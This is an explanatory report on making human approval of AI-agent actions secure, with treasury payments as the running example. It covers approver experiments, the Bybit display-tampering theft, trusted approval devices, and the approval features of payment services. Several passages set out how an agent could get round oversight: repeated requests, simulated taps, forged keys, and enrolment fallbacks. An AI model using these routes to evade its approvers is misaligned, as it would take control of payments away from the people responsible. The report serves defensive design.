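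With the trusted card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and only the card displayed it. Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 gave the placeholder as the reason, and one model objected that the agent "sends a placeholder rather than the requested report.txt". Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders cannot explain the 98% refusal rate for harmful requests. It would still be 92% if every refusal based partly on a placeholder were counted as a miss.

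Models differed a lot in how many harmless requests they blocked. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro both refused every harmful card, but Gemini blocked none of the harmless ones while GPT-6 blocked 39%. Anyone who designs cards for people can expect approvers to block some harmless requests too, since a more detailed card gives them more to object to. Messages and attachments should therefore appear on the card in the form people are used to reading.

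Unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent, the models were hardly affected by the agent's explanation. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. This is encouraging for automated review, but the explanation may influence a tired manager much more.

Kodathala and colleagues tested only 34 requests, all of which they wrote by hand. The model calls cost $8.48 in total, so a company could afford to have a model check each card before the manager sees it, although they didn't test a model and a person together.

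### Repeated requests and standing permissions

An agent can ask again after a refusal. In one scenario, the agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in a session, and without limits the human-like approver always agreed to one eventually. The full design allowed one open request per session, merged duplicates, capped the number of requests per minute and locked the agent out after three refusals. Attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

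A simple calculation shows why. If an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one request is approved is 49% after three requests and more than 99% after 30. A lockout reduces $n$ but not $p$, which falls only if the card is clearer or the approver is more careful. Most frameworks don't limit $n$. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven agent runtimes. None of the seven limited the number of requests, and in five of them an agent could open 20 at once.

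Standing permissions reduce the number of requests, but whether they also reduced successful attacks depended on who granted them. In one scenario, the user had approved routine status emails, and the agent then tried to send one to somebody new. Without a standing permission, the human-like approver saw an ordinary card for the email and missed the new recipient 20% of the time. With one, the software checked the recipient against the permission, and the attack never succeeded. But for the careless approver, standing permissions raised the attack success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

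The researchers also varied how often the gateway asked for approval, assuming that each request makes the approver a little more likely to agree to the next. When the gateway asked about every action, 35% of attacks got through, compared with 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% got through, mostly using actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changes if people tire faster or slower than assumed, so the figures are weak grounds for choosing one. A limit on combined payments had a more definite effect. It stopped every attempt to split a large payment into small ones that needed no approval, an attack that always succeeded without the limit.

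### The Bybit theft

The experiments never tampered with a display. Thieves did so in February 2025, when they robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai.

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit began a routine transfer from its cold wallet, which stores funds it doesn't need every day. At least three people had to approve the transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that thieves had altered what those people saw. It puts the loss at 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, plus other assets. *Communications of the ACM* valued the theft at $1.46 billion.

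Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) explains that the approvers' screens showed the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves therefore did not need the approvers' private keys. The right people had signed exactly the transaction that ran, so the approval was cryptographically bound to it. Requiring three approvers did not help because they all relied on the same false display.

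Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave the final confirmation on a separate Ledger device. According to Safeheron, which sells its own wallet service, Zhou had checked the destination address on the computer, but the device displayed only technical parameters, not the complete transaction. Accounts differ on how much Zhou was to blame. Cyfrin Updraft, a training site for blockchain developers, stresses that he admitted to not fully checking the device. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, argues that the hardware could not display the details in a meaningful form, so the approvers could only trust what the computer showed. Both accounts can be true. A specialist might have noticed that the parameters did not describe a transfer, but a company should not depend on its chief executive to decode them under time pressure.

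The Bybit case complicates the argument for separate hardware. Bybit had a second device when it faced the threat such devices are supposed to counter, but the screen did not show the approver in plain words that control of the wallet would change.

### Clear signing

In cryptocurrency, blind signing means approving data that the wallet cannot show in readable form. The remedy is clear signing, in which the wallet translates the data before asking for approval. Making an Ethereum transaction readable is harder than doing so for a bank transfer, because the transaction often calls a smart contract, a program stored on the network, and each program can define its own commands.

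An earlier standard, EIP-712, had applications send labelled fields with the data, so that a wallet could display an amount or a recipient. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls this a step forward but not enough. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons: programmers choose command names for other programmers, a whole number may stand for a date or a percentage, and a wallet cannot display an amount properly without knowing the currency and the position of the decimal point. For example, the dollar-linked token USDC has six decimal places, so a payment of 1,000 USDC appears in the raw data as 1000000000.

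ERC-7730 provides the missing information in a separate file called a descriptor, which the developers of an application would normally write. The wallet uses it in four steps:

1. It checks that the descriptor applies to this contract on this network, and otherwise must not use it.
2. It finds the entry for the command in the transaction, such as "transfer".
3. It converts each value, so that a raw number becomes an amount with its currency and an address can become a known name.
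4. It displays labelled fields, such as "Amount" and "To" under the heading "Send", or one sentence containing the same values.

If the wallet cannot fill in the sentence, it shows the plain heading instead. In the example from Ethereum's developer guide, *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, the wallet replaces a string of raw code with "Swap" and shows 1,000 USDC to send and at least 0.42 WETH (another token) to receive.

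The descriptor is separate from the transaction, so it works with contracts that already exist. However, the approver must also trust another party, because a wrong descriptor would make a genuine trusted display show a false statement. Anyone may submit a descriptor to the public registry. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, describes how independent reviewers can vouch for a descriptor's accuracy while each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Four Pillars points out that nobody pays reviewers specifically for this work, and that two wallets may display the same transaction differently. There is also no settled way to withdraw a bad descriptor. In the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, one participant argues that wallets should treat a descriptor removed as malicious differently from one that never existed.

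The non-profit Ethereum Foundation took over the registry from Ledger in May 2026. On 7 May it held 346 descriptors from 44 projects, by Four Pillars' count, which covers only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. The 44 projects include Safe, whose wallet software Bybit used. ERC-7730 is still a draft, and Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, by one of the contributors, acknowledges that extending the standard to millions of contracts will be difficult. Bankless reported that Ledger's wallets already supported clear signing at the launch. According to Unchained, the rival maker Trezor told reporters that it planned full support by the end of June.

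Clear signing on the computer alone would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the thieves controlled what the computer displayed. Four Pillars argues that the approvers could have stopped the theft if their hardware wallets had displayed an intent such as "replacing contract logic" and they had read it. That seems right, but it requires a correct descriptor, a wallet that supports it, and an approver who reads the wallet's screen even when the computer's screen looks normal.

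The task is easier for a corporate treasury because a bank transfer has only a few fields, all known in advance. One well-made template can cover nearly all transfers, and the company can write it without waiting for a registry. But anyone who can edit the template can mislabel every payment that passes through it, so changing it should require a second person's approval, as changing the payment limits does.

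## Choosing the device on which people approve

The approval device needs a display the agent cannot alter, an input the agent cannot operate, and a signing key that demonstrably stays inside the device. Without the first two, the agent could draw a different card over a correct template or press the approve button itself. The key lets the executor verify that a signature came from the device and not from the agent signing with a key of its own.

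These tests follow from a formal result of October 2026. In *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has taken complete control of the computer a person works on. They assume that the executor is honest and does exactly what the person approved, and ask how it can tell her approval from one the agent produced.

### Why the laptop alone is never enough

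If the finance manager's only device is a laptop that the agent controls, everything she sees and sends passes through that laptop. The agent can work out which message she would send to approve a payment, and send it while she looks at something else. The executor receives the same message either way. A cleverer protocol can't prevent this, because the laptop can produce any message that would count as her approval.

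The proof assumes that she and the executor share no secret at the start. A password would not help, because she would have to type it on the same laptop and the agent would then have it.

Something outside the agent's control therefore has to take part. Breckenridge and colleagues call it a trusted entity. It is usually a device, though a bank branch where the manager appears in person would also do. Having one is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that can pose as the manager may also be able to pose as her device. The device needs a protected link to the person and another to the executor:

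- For the link to the person, either the device can show her something the agent cannot read, or she can tell the device something the agent cannot forge.
- For the link to the executor, either the executor can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the executor something the agent cannot forge.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure approval procedure exists if and only if both links exist. Each link can take either form. For example, a device with a private screen could show the payment and a fresh random code, which the manager types into her compromised laptop if she agrees. The agent never sees the code on the device, so it cannot send the code before she does. In most products, she instead confirms on the device and the device signs.

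With either route, the agent can still block or delay an approval.

### Display, input and key

A display is suitable for approvals if the agent cannot show the person a fake request that appears to come from the device. A hardware wallet's screen meets this test. A browser window on the agent's computer does not, because software can copy it pixel for pixel. Emails and text messages also fail because their senders are easy to fake.

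Without a trusted display, a manager can approve the wrong payment even when she presses the button herself. A button press conveys only yes or no, so the device needs the display to establish which payment she agreed to. It does not need one if she enters the payee and amount on its keypad, because her input then contains those details.

An input passes if software cannot simulate it. The keyboard of the agent's computer fails, and so does a tap on a phone's touchscreen. Phones have accessibility tools that read the screen and tap for people with disabilities, and agents that operate phones commonly use the same tools. A fingerprint sensor passes because it sends its readings to secure hardware, bypassing the phone's operating system. The buttons on a hardware wallet also pass. If a device asks only for a tap or button press that software can simulate, the agent can give the approval itself,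 even when the display is accurate. A fresh code on a private screen, as described above, prevents this because the agent cannot read the code.

The executor needs evidence that the device created the manager's signing key. This evidence is usually an *attestation*, a certificate that can be traced to the manufacturer. Without it, the executor can't distinguish her key from one the agent created and registered in her name. The attestation should also show that nobody can copy the key out of the device, since a copy could sign payments anywhere.

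How much a copy matters depends on whom the company is guarding against. An honest manager might lock her copy in a safe, but a manager who is tired of approving forty payments a day could give hers to the agent, and the executor would not detect it. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore rate each device twice, once for an honest approver and once for an approver who wants the agent to approve in her place. A company that relies on separation of duties needs a device that is adequate in both cases, because that rule exists to restrain insiders. Such a device also makes it hard for an approver to blame the agent for a payment she approved herself.

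### How common devices compare

The table below puts the classification by Breckenridge and colleagues into words.

| Device | Display | Input | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | Fails: the agent may read or imitate the message | Fails: the person types the code into the agent's computer | Has none | Fails |
| Code-generating app | Fails: never shows the action | Fails: same reason | Fails: the computer shows the secret at enrolment | Fails |
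| Push-approval app | Passes | Passes with a fingerprint or face scan | Fails: the executor gets no proof of where the key is | Fails |
| Security key without a screen | Fails: has none | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Attested phone app | Passes if the operating system is intact | Passes with a fingerprint or face scan | Passes | Passes |
| Bank card reader | Passes | Passes | The bank puts the key in the card, but the approver can lend out card and PIN | Passes with an honest approver only |
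| Hardware with its own screen | Passes | Passes | Passes with a suitable app | Passes |

The ratings for closed-source apps are based on documentation and assumptions about how the apps work. The only attested phone app in the table is Countersign, which the researchers built themselves. A device rated "fail" can still be useful. A security key, for example, keeps out a thief who has stolen a password, but it cannot protect a payment from an agent that controls the computer.

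Of the devices that fail, push-approval apps come closest to passing. The rating is for Duo Mobile in its strictest configuration, because the other two apps considered, Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify, approve only logins to their makers' own platforms. Duo can display an arbitrary action and require a fingerprint, but enrolment uses an activation code shown on the computer, and the company receives no evidence of which key Duo accepted. If the company trusts Duo to check keys, display the right text and report answers honestly, it could get full protection on Android phones. But it could not verify that Duo does these things, and it would have no proof to give an auditor.

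Bank card readers, such as Barclays' PINsentry, avoid most of the display problem. The manager inserts her bank card, enters her PIN and the transaction details on the reader's keypad, then types the code shown on the reader into her laptop. A compromised laptop could show her a false account number, so she has to copy the number from a source the agent hasn't altered. Only the bank that issued the card can check the code, so she cannot use the reader to approve a software deployment.

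Two kinds of dedicated hardware pass in full. The Wultra Talisman is a security key with its own screen and keypad, which banks and other companies issue to their customers. It receives the action through WebAuthn, shows it on the screen and signs after the user enters a PIN. Ledger's wallets pass only with an app written for the purpose. They contain a suitable attested key, but none of the apps Ledger ships uses it for approvals, so a wallet used as delivered doesn't provide the protection in the table.

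### A touch without a screen

When a manager approves a payment by touching a YubiKey, a security key made by Yubico, the signature shows that somebody touched the key. The key has no screen, so she reads the payment details on her laptop or phone and can trust the approval only as far as she can trust that screen.

Touching a security key proves only that somebody touched it while a computer was asking for a signature. If the computer displayed a harmless change and requested a signature for a destructive one, the cryptographic evidence would look the same. Marketing for approval with security keys tends to blur the difference between touching the key and approving a specific action. An article excerpted by the FIDO Alliance, for example, describes touching a YubiKey to approve a database change and concludes that the touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

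Yubico began general sales of security keys with firmware 5.8, the latest version of their internal software, on 21 July (Yubico, 2026). The firmware's new signing extension lets the key sign a message exactly as it stands, without the website data that a login signature includes. It uses a separate credential that nobody can use to log in. An executor could therefore ask for a signature on the action record itself. Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a person to touch the key to sign before an automated workflow changes the structure of a production database.

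Yubico's 5.8 firmware is on sale, but its signing extension is a preview and, according to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, is likely to change before the specifications are final. The FIPS series, which some organisations must use because it is validated against a US government standard, stays on version 5.7.4. A company loses little by waiting, because an ordinary passkey can already sign a payment's digest as its challenge. With either method, the key has no screen to show the payment.

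In a joint article with Yubico, Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting describes a design that adds a separate display. IBM's agents propose an action, and a policy engine determines whether a person must approve it. If so, Auth0 sends the approver details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" using CIBA, the standard for requesting approval on another device. The approver reads them and touches her YubiKey.

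Showing the details on a phone and approving with the touch of a security key could work well if the agent cannot reach the phone. The company would have to check that the key signs the same record the phone displayed. The article describes the touch as proof of presence but doesn't say what the key signs, so its claim that the approval clearly proves a particular person authorised the action goes too far. The sample request also omits the account number. IBM, Auth0 and Yubico give no release date.

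Yubico's other product for agents is the Role Delegation Token, a signed statement that a person has approved an action within a stated scope. Yubico (2026) announced in March that Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, would check these tokens. A workflow would stop at a point such as a production deployment until an authorised person signed a token with a YubiKey. A key alone cannot enforce that stop, and Yubico's product chief, Albert Biketi, says in the announcement that hardware evidence without enforcement is "a signature with no enforcement point". The key has no screen, so the approver depends on another device to show her the token's contents. The companies promised early access from the second quarter of 2026 but gave no date for general release.

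### Ledger's tools for agents

The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) describes an open-source toolkit, launched on 16 July, that lets an agent read balances and draft cryptocurrency transactions but requires a person to sign each one on a Ledger device, which has a screen. Some rival wallets let agents act alone within limits set by the user. The toolkit includes instructions that help coding agents build Ledger approvals into other applications, and the payments company MoonPay has already added them. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) also lists command-line tools for institutions, which cover Ledger's enterprise service and accounts that need several signatures.

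The same devices can act as security keys for services such as GitHub, and a company might use them this way for deployments. This is much weaker than approving one deployment, because the person approves a login and the agent can then do many things in that session.

The April roadmap in Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) scheduled two further tools for the third quarter of 2026. Agent Intents is an approval queue. The user registers an agent with her device, the agent submits structured requests, and she reviews them on the device when she has time. Agent Policies would let an agent act without asking within limits such as $500 a day. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for storing keys, would enforce the limits and send anything beyond them to a person. In the terms used here, such policies would be standing permissions.

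Only the queue, now called Agent Intent instead of Agent Intents, seems to have been released. Ledger now documents for developers how to register an agent and use the queue, but warns that the tools are in early development and may change. The documentation doesn't mention Agent Policies. Ledger's product page, *Stay in control of your keys*, still lists both as "coming soon", so a buyer should check with Ledger before planning to use either.

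| Product | Status in December 2026 | Where the approver reads the details |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger Agent Stack | Released in July; in early development | On the device |
| Ledger Agent Intent | Usable according to the documentation, "coming soon" on the product page | On the device |
| Ledger Agent Policies | Announced only | Nowhere for actions within the limits; otherwise on the device |
| YubiKey firmware 5.8 | On sale; signing extension is a preview | On another screen |
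| Role Delegation Tokens with Delinea | Early access promised from the second quarter | On another screen |
| Yubico, IBM and Auth0 | Published design without a release date | On whichever screen receives the request |

For most treasuries, the bigger limitation is that Ledger's tools are for cryptocurrency. The documentation has no example of an ordinary bank transfer, though it has one in which an agent finds a flight and drafts the payment through Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. A company that wants to approve supplier payments on a Ledger device would have to build the connection between its payment system and the device itself, including the app that uses the attested key.

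### Phones or dedicated hardware

Approvers already carry phones and know how to use them. A phone's screen has room for the full account number, the invoice and a comparison with the last payment. A small hardware wallet would need several screens to show much of this. Some corporate finance products rely on phones. Ripple's *Sign intents*, part of the manual for a service that stores companies' digital assets, tells users to sign every request, approval and refusal with a phone app.

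Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to find out whether a phone can pass all three tests. On Android it works like this:

1. At enrolment, the executor sends a random challenge. The phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware and returns the public half with an attestation that leads back to Google. This shows which app created the key, that nobody can export it, and that every signature requires a fingerprint or face scan.
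2. Google also confirms that the phone runs an unmodified operating system and the genuine app.
3. When a request arrives, the app displays it, prevents other apps from drawing over it and checks that nothing covers the window.
4. The approver scans her fingerprint, and the secure hardware signs the exact text on the screen.
5. The executor checks the signature and a fresh confirmation from Google before it acts.

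The system needed little new code, about 1,000 lines for the server and 150 for each app. The researchers tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex.

The weak point on a phone is between steps 3 and 4. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time, so the approver depends on the app and the operating system to show her what she is signing. Google's fresh confirmation helps, but it can miss a compromise that happened after the phone last started. The iPhone version assumes more, because Apple doesn't tell the executor whether someone has modified the operating system, and the app itself has to enforce the fingerprint or face scan. Since Apple's attestation happens only once, at enrolment, a later compromise could go unnoticed.

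Android Protected Confirmation, which has been withdrawn, used an isolated part of the processor to draw the prompt and sign the message with a digest of what it had displayed, so the approver did not have to trust the rest of the phone. It fell out of use because few developers adopted it and it was expensive to maintain. Other very secure approval features that depend on many companies' support could be withdrawn too.

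A dedicated device avoids dependence on a phone's operating system. The agent cannot run software on a Ledger wallet, whose secure chip either controls the buttons or touchscreen directly or checks the firmware of the part that does. The company has to buy the device, commission an app and persuade people to carry it. It also has to trust the supply chain. Martin (2026), in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases*, reported in October that Ledger devices from one Southeast Asian reseller contained hidden implants that could read the screen. Thieves used the implants to obtain users' recovery phrases and take their funds. The devices could still pass Ledger's authenticity check, because the check verifies the secure chip, which was untouched, and does not detect hardware added around it.

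No experiment has yet shown which choice of device leads to fewer bad payments. Kodathala and colleagues measured no gain from a second device, but their attacker never controlled the computer's display. For most approvers, an attested phone app with a fingerprint scan seems a reasonable choice, as long as no agent operates the same phone. Dedicated hardware makes more sense for the few people who can release very large or irreversible payments, because the company would need to buy only a few devices and a single failure would cost much more.

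### Enrolment, loss and departure

The formal result takes for granted that the right person has the device. In practice, the company establishes this at enrolment, and an attacker who manages to enrol a device of their own has no need to defeat anyone else's. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling from a session the person opened before the agent could have taken over the computer, or having the device collect biometric data. A company can be stricter:

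1. Buy the device from its manufacturer or a seller the company can vouch for, and record the serial number.
2. Have an administrator check the employee's identity in person and set up the device on a computer that no agent uses.
3. Let the device create its own key. The executor sends a fresh challenge and checks from the attestation that the device is genuine, that the key cannot leave it, and that each signature needs a PIN, a fingerprint or a button press.
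4. Have a second administrator approve the directory entry that links the key to the employee's name and payment limits.
5. Ask the employee to approve one harmless test action and refuse another.
6. Enrol a spare device in the same way and lock it away.

If the company uses ordinary passkeys, it should choose ones that stay on a single device. Many passkeys synchronise through a personal cloud account, so anyone who gets into that account may also get the key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which describes a design not yet fully built, recommends device-bound passkeys for approvers' long-term use.

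An employee who loses a device should be able to report it at any hour, and the executor should then immediately stop accepting the device's key. The executor should also cancel any approvals signed with that key if it hasn't yet acted on them, since nobody knows who gave the latest ones. Another authorised approver takes over until the employee has collected the spare device.

Companies are tempted to offer an easier way to enrol a replacement device. Suppose the finance manager's device passes every test, but the approval service lets her enrol a replacement with an emailed code. Anyone who can read her mailbox can then enrol a device and approve payments in her name. That may include the agent, which reads the mailbox for invoices. Her approvals are only as safe as the emailed code, which failed all three tests. A help desk that enrols a new device after a phone call creates the same problem.

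Push-approval apps often have fallback routes, including passcodes, text messages and re-enrolment from a backup. These make sense for logins, where locking people out is the greater worry. For payment approvals, the company should switch them off or make them as strict as the original enrolment.

Countersign deliberately has no way to recover a lost key. An employee who loses one enrols again and gets a new key, which takes some time but means there is no backup copy to steal. This is harder for cryptocurrency wallets, because the key controls the funds directly. Their owners keep a recovery phrase, often 24 words, that recreates the key on another device. Whoever has the phrase can sign without the original device, so a company that needs one should keep it offline and make sure no single person can retrieve it. For bank payments and deployments, the executor can accept a new key, so the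 company needs no recovery phrase.

When an approver leaves or changes jobs, the company should revoke her key before her authority ends, collect both devices and remove any separate rights she has at the bank. It should keep the public key, marked with the revocation date, because auditors need it to check old receipts. It also needs to review the standing permissions she signed, because an agent could otherwise keep paying suppliers on her authority after she has left. In Ganesan's design, an agent's credentials depend on a permission signed by a named person, and the authenticator destroys the corresponding keys when the company's login system revokes access. A company without such automation has to list the permissions she signed and have somebody else renew or cancel each one.

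## Preparing and releasing treasury payments

A supplier payment passes through seven steps between the invoice and the bank statement, and only one of them needs the approval device. An agent can do much of the work in the other six, as long as none of its credentials allow it to move money.

### The seven steps

1. Match the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt. Accountants call this a three-way match. It establishes that the company ordered the goods, that they arrived and that the supplier is charging the agreed price. The agent needs only read access to the mailbox and the purchasing system. If the documents disagree, it reports the difference to a person.
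2. Check the payee. The agent compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the company's supplier records. It can read those records but has no credential for changing them.
3. Draft the payment. The agent uses a pass that lets it submit payment requests to the executor and do nothing else. It includes the invoice number, so that the executor can reject a second request for the same invoice.
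4. Route the request. The executor applies the company's policy to decide who must approve, based on the amount, the payee's history and who instructed the agent. The agent needs no credential here and doesn't choose the approver.
5. Approve or refuse. The approver reads the card on her device and signs with the key inside it. The agent can fetch a missing document for her, using the same read access as in step 1.
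6. Release the payment. The executor checks the signature and its expiry, then sends the order with the bank credential, which the agent never holds. The agent learns only whether the payment went out.
7. Reconcile the account. The agent downloads the bank statement with a read-only credential and compares every outgoing payment with an approved record. A payment with no approval at all is the most serious finding, since it means that money can leave by another route.

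An agent that misread an invoice in step 1 may misread it again in step 7. A simple program should therefore compare the amounts and references, and an employee who neither prepared nor approved the payments should look into any differences.

Commercial payment services rarely divide permissions this neatly, so a company has to find out what each credential allows before giving it to an agent.

### Mercury, Stripe and Fintoc

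Mercury provides business bank accounts in the United States. Mercury's *Send Money* describes two endpoints (web addresses that each accept one kind of request) that software can use to pay a supplier.

The first endpoint sends payments immediately, bypassing the company's approval rules. Its main control is a list of permitted IP addresses, and Mercury refuses requests from any other address. The list blocks a thief who uses a copied credential from another computer, but it doesn't stop a payment from an agent that runs on a listed server and has misread an invoice.

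The second endpoint holds the payment in a queue until somebody approves it in Mercury's web dashboard. The approver needs permission to send money and can't be the person who created the API token, which is the credential the software uses. A company can't relax this rule, even by switching off Mercury's separation-of-duties setting. If only one user has permission to send money, Mercury suggests either adding a colleague or using the endpoint that pays immediately. If an agent prepares the payments, the company should add the colleague.

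The choice of token therefore matters more than the approval rules. A read-write token can send money and manage recipients, but a company can restrict a custom token to a single endpoint. Mercury's *Request to send money* calls the permission for queued payments "Send Money with Approval", and this is the only write permission an agent needs to draft payments.

Even with that token, the company has some checks to do. Mercury compares the approver with the token's creator, not with the person who instructed the agent. If an IT administrator created the token, a finance clerk with permission to send money could tell the agent to pay somebody and then approve the payment herself. The request identifies the payee by a recipient number, and the bank details are in a separate record that other software may be able to edit. Before relying on the queue, a company should use Mercury's test environment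 to find out what happens to a waiting payment when those details change.

Duplicate payments can get through too. Mercury blocks a payment if the same account has sent the same amount to the same recipient by the same method in the past 24 hours. It checks this when the agent creates the request, but not again at approval, and the software making the request can turn the check off. Two requests for one invoice, created on Monday and Wednesday, could both be waiting for approval on Thursday, and the company's own check on invoice numbers would have to catch the second. This matters most for real-time payments, which can be as large as $10 million and generally can't be canceled by the sender.

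Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses tag an API key as belonging to an agent. Certain actions with that key then need approval by default. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists them: outgoing payments, outgoing transfers, payouts, currency conversions, refunds and subscription cancellations. When the agent attempts one, Stripe returns an error and opens an approval request, which a designated reviewer answers in the web dashboard or the mobile app. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action, so the agent doesn't need to resubmit it. Requests expire if nobody approves them within 14 days.

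Administrators can change or delete these default rules. Stripe also lets a company require approval for changes to the rules. A treasury should turn this on first, since otherwise one administrator could remove the protection alone.

Mercury doesn't let the creator of a token approve payments made with it, so a company's only user can't approve their own agent's payments. Stripe treats the agent's key as an independent party, so a sole administrator can approve whatever their own agent requests. Stripe's arrangement lacks the separation of duties that would restrain a dishonest administrator.

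Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes tools, still in public preview, that let an agent send money, convert currencies and set up recipients. Each tool has its own permission. By default, sending money requires approval but setting up a recipient does not, so a reviewer might first see a new supplier's account when the payment is already waiting for approval. It is safer to withhold the recipient permission from the agent and have an employee add recipients. An agent can also connect through an employee's login, but an agent key is better because Stripe defines its default rules for those keys.

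Fintoc, a Latin American payments company, ties each approval to specific actions but doesn't always ask for approval. According to Fintoc's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an agent can request one approval for up to 50 calls to the same operation. The agent submits the exact parameters of every call, and a person sees them all in one form. Once approved, each call can run at most once and only with its approved parameters. The approval expires after 15 minutes. If the agent retries a call, it gets the earlier result, and a failed call needs a new approval.

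All of this depends on the program the person uses to access the agent. If the program can display Fintoc's form, every call that changes data needs confirmation; otherwise, the agent makes the change without an approval step from Fintoc. A company can avoid the problem by granting view-only permissions, and it should test the form in the program its staff use before granting more.

Fintoc's agents can't pay suppliers. They can list outgoing transfers but not create them, and Fintoc deliberately left out a tool for paying invoices. Refunds are an exception because the money goes back to the customer who paid, and the company can cancel a refund while it is pending. With the right permissions, an agent can also invite users and add permitted internet addresses, neither of which it needs for treasury work.

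| | Mercury, queued payment | Stripe, agent key | Fintoc, program with forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval covers | One payment | One action | Up to 50 exact calls |
| Who approves | A user with permission to send money, other than the token's creator | A designated reviewer, other than the requester | The person using the agent |
| Where | Web dashboard | Web dashboard or mobile app | The agent's own program |
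| Time limit | None stated | 14 days to answer | 15 minutes after approval |
| Can pay suppliers | Yes | Yes, in public preview | No |
| Requires separate hardware | No | No | No |

Stripe's time limit restricts how long a request can wait for an answer, while Fintoc's restricts how long the agent can use the answer.

None of the three requires separate hardware or describes the approver's device signing the payment. Stripe comes closest, since a reviewer can approve in its mobile app on a phone that the agent can't reach, but it also accepts approvals from the web dashboard. A company that wants the protection of a second device has to require its reviewers to use one, or put its own executor in front of the payment service and keep the service's credentials there.

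### EBICS: upload in one place, sign in another

European companies that pay through several banks often send files of payments from their treasury software. One standard for this is EBICS, the Electronic Banking Internet Communication Standard, which German banks developed and French banks later adopted. It has long allowed one system to upload a file and authorised people to sign it elsewhere.

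Zentraler Kreditausschuss' *EBICS specification* (2010), from what was then the German banking industry's joint committee, calls this the distributed electronic signature. There have been newer versions since, but SIX's *Application form for EBICS VEU* (2026), from the company that runs Switzerland's payment infrastructure, still uses the same kinds of signature and the same commands. The procedure works as follows:

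1. The treasury system uploads the payment file with a transport signature, which submits the file but doesn't authorise it.
2. The bank checks which signatures the order needs. If some are missing, it stores the order together with the digest of the file.
3. A signer asks the bank which orders are waiting for her. The answer includes each order's type and number, who submitted it, how many signatures it needs and how many it has.
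4. She can request more. Depending on what the bank supports, she receives the digest and the names of earlier signers, the individual payments with their accounts, amounts and dates, or the complete file.
5. She signs the digest. The bank releases the order once it has enough signatures from people with the right authority.

The bank limits how long the order can wait. Any one authorised signer can also cancel it by signing the same digest as a cancellation.

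Companies assign signature rights on SIX's form. Class E lets a person authorise payments alone. Class A is a first signature and class B a second, and two B signatures together aren't enough. Class T is the transport signature, and it is the only right the form allows for a "technical participant", the software that uploads files. An agent with this credential can prepare and submit any payment but can't release one. For banks that don't support several participants, the form offers a single "corporate seal" with the right to sign alone. A company shouldn't accept this fallback for a connection that an agent uses, because one credential would then be enough to both submit and release a payment.

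What the signer sees depends on her software and the bank. If her software downloads the complete file, displays the payments and calculates the digest itself, she signs what she has read, provided the software does these things correctly. The specification also allows her to sign a digest that the bank supplies or that she receives another way, such as by email. The bank takes its digest from the submitter's signature. A signer who sees only that digest and a total is approving whatever the treasury system uploaded, much as Bybit's approvers did. The Swiss form lists the commands for the overview, the signature and the cancellation, but not the one for downloading individual payments. A treasury should ask its bank for that command too, and check that the signing software uses it.

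EBICS has a clear advantage over the payment services above because the bank itself verifies the signature, so an intruder who takes over the company's treasury system still can't release a file. However, EBICS doesn't require the signer to keep her key on a device with a trusted display. If she signs on the computer where the agent works, her approval is only nominally separate from the agent.

### What European law requires

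*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the current rules that banks and other payment providers in the European Union must follow when tying an approval to a payment. The rules build on *strong customer authentication*, which means checking at least two of three things: something the payer knows, something the payer has, and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

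For remote payments, Article 5 of the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. The provider must also protect the information displayed to the payer. These rules bind the approval to the amount and payee, but the article doesn't cover the payment date, the invoice number or the reason for paying.

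For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the specified payees. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which supervises how national authorities apply the rules, confirmed to Malta's central bank that this covers every account number in a file, even if there are thousands. According to the EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, changing, adding or deleting a single account number must invalidate the code.

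The batch rule still has a gap, because it mentions the total but not the individual amounts. If somebody swapped the amounts of two payments in a batch, the total and the list of payees would stay the same, and the rule as written wouldn't require the code to fail. A signature over the whole file, as in EBICS, would fail after such a swap. The EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* also sets a low standard for what the payer sees. It requires only that she can check the list of payees if she wishes, so a bank can comply by putting the list behind a link, even if payers never open it.

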